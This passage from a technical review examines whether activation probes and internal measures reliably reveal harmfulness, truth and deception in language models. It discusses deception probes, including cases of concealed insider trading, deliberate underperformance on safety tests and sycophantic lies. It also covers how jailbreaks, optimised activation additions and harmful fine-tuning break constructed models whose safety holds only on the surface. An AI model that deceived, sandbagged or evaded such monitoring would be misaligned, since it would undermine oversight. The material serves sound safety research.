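$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1^T & 1 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ a_{d+1}^T & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ \vdots \\ y_{d+1} \end{pmatrix}$$

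There are $d+1$ equations and $d+1$ unknowns, and "general position" means that the matrix has an inverse, so a solution exists for every choice of labels. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can split three points in any way unless they lie on one line.

Activations in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts. A researcher with 1,000 prompts could label them by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe that gets every one right. Even at twice the limit, 8,194 prompts, a linear probe can perfectly fit half of all possible labellings.

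Testing on held-out prompts exposes this kind of memorisation, because a probe trained to predict coin tosses will score about 50% on new ones. It doesn't expose a shortcut that the training and test prompts share. If every harmful prompt in a collection begins with "How to" and none of the benign ones do, a probe that detects "How to" will also classify the held-out prompts correctly.

### Control tasks and selectivity

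Researchers who studied grammar in language models met a version of this problem before safety researchers did. They could train a probe to read a word's part of speech from its activation with high accuracy, but perhaps the activation merely identified the word and the probe memorised the rest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

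$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, show why accuracy is not enough. All figures are percentages, or differences between them.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
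| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest learns meaningless tags nearly as well. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's first two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

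Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues later questioned what selectivity measures in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argued that researchers should use the best probe they can get, however complex, to estimate how much information an activation holds. They also proved that a model's activations can't hold more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, since the model computes them from the sentence. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much.

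That result matters for safety probes because whether a prompt is harmful depends on its text and on facts about the world. Some classifier could therefore recover the answer from the activations of almost any model, including one with no safety training. Models can still differ in how easy the answer is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising arbitrary labels requires a long message, so the score penalises memorisation without the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

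Selectivity can also rank probes wrongly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks rely on the assumption that the probe must learn random labels without help from the model's representations, and that assumption had failed.

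#### Control labels for whole prompts

Safety researchers usually probe whole prompts, and most prompts occur only once. If each prompt gets its own random label, any probe will score about 50% on held-out examples of the control task. A probe that scores 99% on the real labels then has a selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) of 49 points, even if it detects only a question mark. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels assigned to inputs. It treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion for probes on whole prompts.

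A better control tests for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of thought will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something beyond position. Researchers could build the same kind of control for a harm probe by shuffling its labels among prompts with the same source, length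 and format.

### Probes for malicious requests

Wording is the shortcut most likely to affect a harm probe, and *False Sense of Security* tests for it directly. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on the last-token, last-layer activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For most tests they used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training sources.

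They then trained each probe on one benign and one harmful dataset and tested it on others. The table shows how often each probe labelled prompts from three unfamiliar datasets as harmful when the harmful training dataset was ForbiddenQuestions. A good probe would have a low percentage in the first column and high percentages in the other two.

| Model | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
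|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

These shares were measured at a fixed threshold. A badly placed threshold could have lowered the figures on harmful prompts, as it could have for the ARCF probes, but it can't fully explain them, because in four of the seven models the probe flagged benign Dolly prompts more often than prompts from either harmful dataset. That wouldn't happen at any threshold if harmful prompts generally had higher scores. Probes trained on another harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, did better but still poorly. The best flagged 43.4% of AdvBench and 16.0% of Dolly.

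To find out what the probes were using, the team first trained naive Bayes classifiers on short runs of words, without access to a language model. These scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts, and mostly above 95%. So a classifier could pass the original test by counting words, although this doesn't prove that the probes did so.

A more direct experiment used the cleaned prompts that had clustered with the harmful originals on the plots. GPT-4o wrote these prompts by swapping harmful words for harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals labelled between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them as benign. The probes also responded to vocabulary, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless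 questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

This is strong evidence that these probes relied on form, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. The training data had no benign prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so nothing in it penalised a probe for using style, and some rewritten prompts are odd enough to be unfamiliar in their own right. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes don't use that understanding. That may well be true, but the four datasets didn't include the rewritten prompts, which were the difficult ones.

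Probes on the first layer, which has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98% on held-out prompts. On unfamiliar harmful prompts, probes did about as badly on models without instruction and safety training (33% to 47% correct) as on models with it (34% to 43%). A high probe score on a safety-trained model is therefore a poor reason to credit the safety training.

### The benign prompts determine the score

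An AUC measures how well a score separates harmful prompts from a particular set of benign ones, so changing the benign set can change the AUC even when the model, the harmful prompts and the scoring method stay the same. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) show how large this change can be in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. Their score doesn't require a trained classifier. They convert each activation at an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, calculate how uncertain that prediction is, and record how consistently the uncertainty rises or falls through the prompt.

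The first comparison was between three harmful datasets and two sources of harmless requests: ordinary chat requests from UltraChat and benign prompts from WildJailbreak. The second used benign prompts from JailbreakBench instead, which resemble harmful requests in style. The table gives the average AUC.

| Model | UltraChat and WildJailbreak benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
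| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the benign prompts tend to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. The AUC was 0.090 for Llama and the StrongREJECT dataset. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score detects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful, and they present it as a comparison with a chosen benign set, not as an absolute detector. If they had stopped after the first two benign sets, the results would have looked like good evidence of a harm signal in the middle layers.

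### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers sometimes have no labels for training a probe. If a model encodes facts that people don't know, nobody can label its statements about them as true or false, and a probe for what the model represents as true would be very useful. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 to find such a probe using only logical consistency.

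CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After normalising the activations to remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No", it fits a probe that assigns each statement a probability. For a question with statements $x^+$ and $x^-$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

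The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second term rules out giving every statement a probability of 50%. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions. For example, let $h = 1$ if the question contains the letter "z" and $h = 0$ if it doesn't, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The first term becomes $[h - h]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the second term is also zero, and a probe for the letter "z" does as well by this standard as a probe for truth.

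The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe trained on real activations might still detect knowledge, so Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS experimentally. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS was supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%, and many of its runs predicted the added word perfectly. When they instead added a sentence in which a character called Alice gave her opinion, the probes predicted that opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude to companies without stating her opinion of each example. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on examples about companies.

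Other unsupervised methods made the same mistakes. One takes the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, and it performs almost as well as CCS on the original benchmarks. This suggests that consistency contributed little to CCS's performance, and that both methods find whatever varies most across the pairs.

Later research has made CCS more stable without solving this problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reformulates CCS so that the solution can be calculated directly. This version performs similarly and no longer depends on a random starting point, but it can still consistently detect the wrong feature.

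Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran broader tests with newer models. The methods included CCS, principal components, prompting, and probes trained on an easy labelled task and meant to carry over to a harder one. On maths problems, adding a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. One would expect this pattern if the methods follow whatever is most prominent to the model. On political statements, nearly every method's true-or-false judgements tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

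The test closest to safety monitoring involved computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they probably would be in real use, the only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe trained only on comparisons of size ("larger than"). It reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B model. No method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues point out that the failure could go unnoticed in real use, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to check them against.

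### How deception probes transfer

Training a probe on labelled data rules out many wrong explanations of what it detects, but only those that conflict with at least one training label. Testing the probe on other datasets is the natural way to find out which wrong explanations remain, and researchers have done this often with probes for deception.

The best-known positive result comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They wrote simple factual statements into the conversation as if the model had said them, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a probe on the model's activations to tell the two instructions apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached AUCs above 0.96 at detecting when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately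 underperformed on a safety test. Those situations look nothing like the training data, so the probe did generalise beyond it. The same kind of probe also raised false alarms on fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to ten deception datasets using another model, Gemma 2 9B. The average AUC was 0.689, with a range from 0.984, on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, to 0.374, on statements the model made under pressure. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in nearly every dataset, but the original probe's direction often separated them poorly.

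They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Choosing the single best wording on separate validation data raised the average AUC only to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they chose the wordings using the test results.

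Truth probes have also had mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional world, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But they almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with AUCs around 0.55. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, which meant that true statements were the ones that broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on these role-play prompts had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements as more truthful than true ones.

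A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. This shows that a common direction exists for these kinds of truth and lying, and that no single narrow dataset was enough to find it. We still don't know whether the joint probe would detect a kind of lie that none of the datasets contained.

Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all of the variation in transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$) with a modified cosine similarity between two probe directions, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations:

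$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^T\,\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^T\,\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^T\,\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Ordinary cosine similarity reached only 0.56, because it gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explains the results well but is less useful for predicting them, because computing it requires $w_B$, a probe already trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those examples can test the first probe directly.

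In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, reached an AUC of 1.0 on lies about other subjects in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper states that the probe may have detected the template. The result therefore supports generalisation across subjects only.

#### Two properties with the same labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates one cause of such failures. In a simple game, a model is given a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit is always also the answer the model is supposed to give, so no amount of this data can determine whether the probe detects the truth or the correct move in the game.

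With rivals, the two labels are opposites. A probe that follows the correct move will rank every case backwards as a truth detector, and its two scores must add up to one:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{move}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that deceived rivals every time after reinforcement learning, the probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC for truth of 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information had therefore not disappeared, and the first probe's score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the bit outright.

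If every harmful prompt in a dataset has a certain style and no benign prompt does, a probe trained on that dataset may detect the style rather than harm. Only prompts that have one without the other, such as harmless requests in that style, can show which one the probe detects.

### Frozen and retrained probes

To study a safety method, researchers usually compare a model before and after safety training. They can reuse the probe fitted before the training (a frozen probe) to test whether the property is still readable along the old direction, or fit new weights to the trained model's activations (a retrained probe) to test whether it is readable along any direction.

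Suppose the centres of the harmful and benign groups lie a distance $D$ apart, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ in every direction. Safety training then rotates the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ and changes nothing else. The AUC of the frozen probe becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $D$ is $4s$, the AUC starts at 0.998. It falls to 0.92 after a rotation of 60 degrees, to 0.69 after 80, and to 0.50 after 90, when the frozen probe does no better than guessing. A retrained probe would score 0.998 every time. The model holds as much information about harm as it ever did, but in a different direction. The formula also shows that a frozen probe can keep a respectable score through a large rotation.

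Using both probes narrows down the explanation.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The property is still readable along the old direction. |
| Low | High | The information has moved. |
| Low | Low | This kind of probe can no longer read the property at this layer and position. |
| High | Low | The retraining data were too few, or differed from the test data. |

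Even the third row doesn't show that the information is gone. It may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that whatever a reader could work out from the prompt probably survives somewhere in the full set of activations.

Ordinary training after pretraining does seem to move these directions. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat models developed from them. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A direction that transfers in one version of a model may therefore transfer less well in a later version.

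They fitted separate probes for each model, though, and retraining a probe can create differences of its own. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a single unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B, which played the secret-bit game under 14 different system prompts. When truth probes were retrained on ally conversations for each prompt, their AUCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. One frozen probe, scored on the same conversations, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the variation came from retraining rather than from the prompts. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Retraining had switched the probe from one reading of the labels to the other, and the usual validation test couldn't detect this because both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations.

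A frozen probe can also be more misleading than a retrained one. In another test, Jayabahu applied probes trained on prompts that stated the bit to prompts from which the model had to infer it. The frozen probe's AUC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. A team using only the frozen probe would have wrongly reported that the model no longer tracked the truth, which was readable in another direction.

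## When activations and behaviour do not change together

Even a probe that detects harm itself shows only that the activations contain information about harm. The third step of the inference is to show that changing the activations affects what the model does. If so, activations and behaviour should usually change together. A safety method that moves the activations further in the intended direction should make the model safer, and two models with similar activations should be about equally safe. Researchers have found exceptions to both predictions.

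### Training on outputs and training on activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety methods that use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain question, or a harmful request that the model refuses. The wrapped prompt adds something that should not change the response, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, or a jailbreak. Both methods aim to make the model respond to the wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one.

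Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an existing method, works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then makes that answer $y$ more likely after the wrapped prompt. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<i}\big)$$

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on activations and doesn't use the answer at all:

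$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ is the current weights, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is the weights before training. The average covers every layer but only the final tokens that the two prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

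The team tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. During BCT training, the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts rose, although it should have fallen if the two methods changed the model in the same way. ACT kept the activations close but barely reduced the BCT loss. Yet the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, as the first row of the table shows. All figures in the table are percentages.

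| Model and test | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B: resists the user's wrong answer | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B: jailbreaks succeed, ClearHarm | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B: jailbreaks succeed, WildguardTest | 51.4 | 43.2 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: jailbreaks succeed, average of both tests | 57.5 | 38.1 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers benign requests | 93.8 | 88.3 | 75.5 |

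On jailbreaks, BCT did much better than ACT, although it also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues had expected that training for consistent activations would either be too hard or make ACT significantly more effective than BCT, because ACT's loss constrains the model's workings more directly. They write that "this expectation was wrong."

The distances come from Gemma 3 4B in the sycophancy experiment, while the jailbreak results of 5.7% and 38.1% come from Gemini 2.5 Flash after separate training against jailbreaks. The study doesn't report how far BCT moved Gemini's activations. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), a later comparison of consistency methods on five models, did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks, so it can't confirm the gap either.

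A little geometry explains how BCT can raise the distance and still work. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the wrapped and clean activations at some layer, and let $g$ be the direction in which a change most affects the model's preference for one answer over another. For small differences, the preference changes by about $g \cdot \delta$, and

$$|g \cdot \delta| \le \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

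There is therefore no effect when the distance is zero, but the effect can be small even when the distance is large. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (3, 4)$, which gives a distance of 5 and an effect of 3. If training changes $\delta$ to $(0, 8)$, the distance rises to 8 and the effect disappears. If training instead changes $\delta$ to $(3, 1)$, the distance falls to about 3.2 and the effect is still 3. BCT can also change $g$ itself by changing the later layers.

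Changing a model's activations can still reduce sycophancy. When the team copied the clean prompt's activations into the wrapped run of Gemma 2 2B, at every layer and prompt position, the model resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. With ACT, the same model did so only 64% of the time. This is probably partly because ACT does not target the activations of the added text, which can still influence the reply. ACT also has few shared tokens to train on when a jailbreak ends with added text. So the ACT results are evidence against using average distance to measure safety, but much weaker evidence against the idea that activations control the behaviour.

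Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in a smaller study of personas, *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They took the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B stores for earlier tokens from a run in which it played an anxious programming student, and copied them into a run in which it played a deadpan nurse. Copying layers 1 to 8 and copying layers 9 to 20 brought the stored vectors about equally close to the student's in the replaced layers, with alignment scores of 0.91 and 0.89. But only copying layers 9 to 20 made the model talk like the student, with 15.5 characteristic phrases per 100 words, compared with practically none for layers 1 to 8. The study used one pair of personas and ten samples per setting, and measured alignment on only one of the ten.

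### Models that differ only when someone disturbs them

Two models can also give matching results on behavioural tests and on a probe, yet differ greatly in how easily they become unsafe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed that this is possible by deliberately making a "dissociated" version of each of three small safety-trained "base" models.

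The team first ran checks that an outside auditor might run. The dissociated models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as their base models and answered ordinary questions about as reliably. The team then trained a probe on each base model to distinguish refusals from harmful replies, froze it, and applied it to the dissociated version. The probes separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly in every model. The gap between a probe's average scores for harmful replies and for refusals changed by at most 0.002 from the base model to the dissociated version.

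The next tests disturbed the models. In one, the team used an automated search to look for a small addition to a middle layer's activations that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to". In another, they fine-tuned each model on harmful examples and counted the training steps until it complied with 80% of harmful requests. Each cell of the table gives the base model's result first and the dissociated version's second.

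| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with direct harmful requests (%) | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 13 / 5 |
| Frozen probe: gap between harmful replies and refusals | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Complies after optimised addition (%) | 3 / 54 | 9 / 86 | 48 / 82 |
| Complies after random addition of the same size (%) | 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 12 / 7 |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
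| The same, with harmful examples from a new source | 20 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5 | 18.3 / 5 |

Random additions of the same size almost never broke the dissociated models, which suggests that the models were not simply fragile. The fine-tuning gap is also convincing, because it appeared in all three repeated runs and with data that had not been used to make the models. The gap may be an underestimate, since the team first checked for compliance at step 5. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, whose base model already complied on 48% of prompts after an optimised addition.

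The behavioural checks were light, however, with only 15 jailbreak prompts. The dissociated Llama complied with five and its base with none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to chance because the other two model pairs did not show it. They also ran a much stronger attack on the two Llama models, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. It succeeded on 13 of 25 requests for the dissociated version and 4 of 25 for the base. A demanding behavioural test could therefore distinguish the Llama models, although a routine one did not.

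The probe wasn't well suited to detecting the difference either. It used activations averaged over the tokens of a reply, and almost any model will represent a refusal differently from a set of harmful instructions because the texts are so different. The models did differ at the last token of the prompt. On a scale where 0 is the base model's average activation and 1 is that of an openly harmful version, the dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 in the middle layer, even on requests they went on to refuse. An auditor would have needed a harmful version to build that scale. Still, the probe's near-identical scores show only that one property, measured at one place, had stayed the same.

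Jiang and colleagues present their models as proof that the gap can exist and don't claim that ordinary training produces it. To see whether it occurs elsewhere, they tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests each. Four had safety training, and in three of those, pushing the activations towards compliance didn't clearly increase compliance more than a random push did. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 requests after the targeted push and 8 after the random one. The fifth model, a version of Llama 3 without its safety training, complied with most requests under either kind of push. The survey is too small to establish how common the gap is.

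The experiments with constructed models also used only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and other AI models judged whether each reply was harmful. Most importantly for generalisation, someone who only types prompts can't add a vector to a model's activations or fine-tune it, so the evidence about unfamiliar prompts comes from the token-search attack, which the team ran on one pair of models.

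### When the loss is itself an activation distance

Some safety methods, like ACT, train a model to reduce a distance between activations, and researchers often report that the distance fell. This confirms that the optimisation worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model became safer, because the distance would fall whether or not the theory behind the method was right.

Self-other overlap training is a good example. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, in which people who show more similar brain responses to their own pain and to others' tend to be more altruistic. They reasoned that a model might deceive less if it represented itself and others more similarly. Their training prompts came in pairs that differed only in who was involved, such as "You intend to steal"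 an item and "Bob intends to steal" it. The loss was the mean squared difference between the two activations at one layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

In the main test, the model's role is to steal a valuable object, and a burglar called Bob, who also wants it, asks which of two rooms it is in. Carauleanu and colleagues counted it as deception if the model sent Bob to the wrong room. They also tested variations of this scenario and two less similar ones, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows values before and after training. The distance in the first row is an average over the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, whereas the loss used the output of a single attention layer.

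| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-other distance, MLP layers | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.527 → 0.527 | 0.593 → 0.315 |
| Deception in the main test (%) | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Deception in the treasure hunt (%) | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Deception in the escape room (%) | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

In the two larger models, deception in treasure hunts fell from nearly 100% to zero, even though the training prompts never mentioned treasure hunts. Asking the models to be honest had achieved almost nothing in the main test. The models still scored at least 95% on a test of whether they understood that Bob's beliefs could differ from their own.

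The changes in distance don't explain the changes in deception. In Mistral, the distance fell by 27%, but deception in the treasure hunt hardly changed. In Gemma, the average distance didn't change, but deception almost disappeared. After seeing the Gemma result, Carauleanu and colleagues measured the distance in the attention layers instead and found that it fell from 11 to 7.67. The change in Gemma may well have been in those layers. But the loss acts on an attention layer, so successful optimisation would produce a fall there, and switching measurements after an unfavourable result makes a favourable one more likely.

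A smaller squared distance doesn't necessarily mean greater similarity. If training multiplied every activation by 0.85 and left their directions unchanged, the squared distance would fall by 28%, slightly more than it did in Mistral. There is no sign that this happened, but also reporting cosine similarity would have ruled it out. More generally, researchers can train a model to satisfy an internal measure without giving it the property the measure is meant to track.

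The same paper contains a more independent test, which did not use the overlap loss. In a simple game, the team trained one agent with a reward for misleading its partner and an honest agent without that reward. The honest agent had greater self-other overlap, and with at least 500 episodes of play, the measure identified the deceptive agent every time. The experiment seems to have used only one trained agent of each kind, so it shows that these two agents differed reliably. Showing that overlap generally goes with honesty would require many separately trained agents.

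### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget particular data, such as private records or dangerous knowledge. They are a good way to test claims that a method has changed a model deeply, because researchers can try to recover the material. If brief fine-tuning restores it, the model had probably kept most of it.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested ten unlearning methods on several models. After a single unlearning request to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on the material to be forgotten fell, in one case from 78.9% to 58.2%. But the main directions of variation in the activations hardly changed, and brief fine-tuning on that material usually brought accuracy back to within a few points of the original.

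To summarise larger changes, they took the first two principal components of the original model at each layer, $v_{l,1}$ and $v_{l,2}$, and measured how far the average activation $\mu_l$ had moved in that plane:

$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\big(v_{l,1}\cdot(\mu_l' - \mu_l)\big)^2 + \big(v_{l,2}\cdot(\mu_l' - \mu_l)\big)^2}$$

Here $\mu_l'$ is the average after unlearning. The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 successive unlearning requests using gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the chosen data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the material to forget and 65.5% on the material to keep.

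| Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Forgotten material, after unlearning | Forgotten material, after relearning | Retained material, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three models, so a tester who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that all three had lost the material. The distances, measured before any relearning, correctly separated the two models that would recover from the one that wouldn't, which is a real success for internal evidence. But the model with the large distance had also lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep, and its activations had changed deeply because the training had severely damaged it.

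Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to remove the chosen material more selectively. Accuracy on that material fell to 37.8%, while accuracy on the retained material fell only to 55.9%. Relearning raised accuracy on the chosen material only to 46.9%. Yet the distance after unlearning was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the table, where recovery was complete. The relearning data probably explain much of the difference in recovery. In the table, the model was retrained on the chosen material, whereas here it was retrained on only half of the retained material. In the main experiments, a tenth of the chosen material had been enough to restore performance. A distance of about 12 therefore doesn't determine whether a model can recover, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can reliably certify lasting unlearning.

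#### Safety behaviour that survives further training

Fine-tuning can also suppress safety behaviour without removing the ability behind it. Reasoning models often refuse fewer harmful requests than similar chat models. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang argues that post-training masks this ability rather than erasing it.

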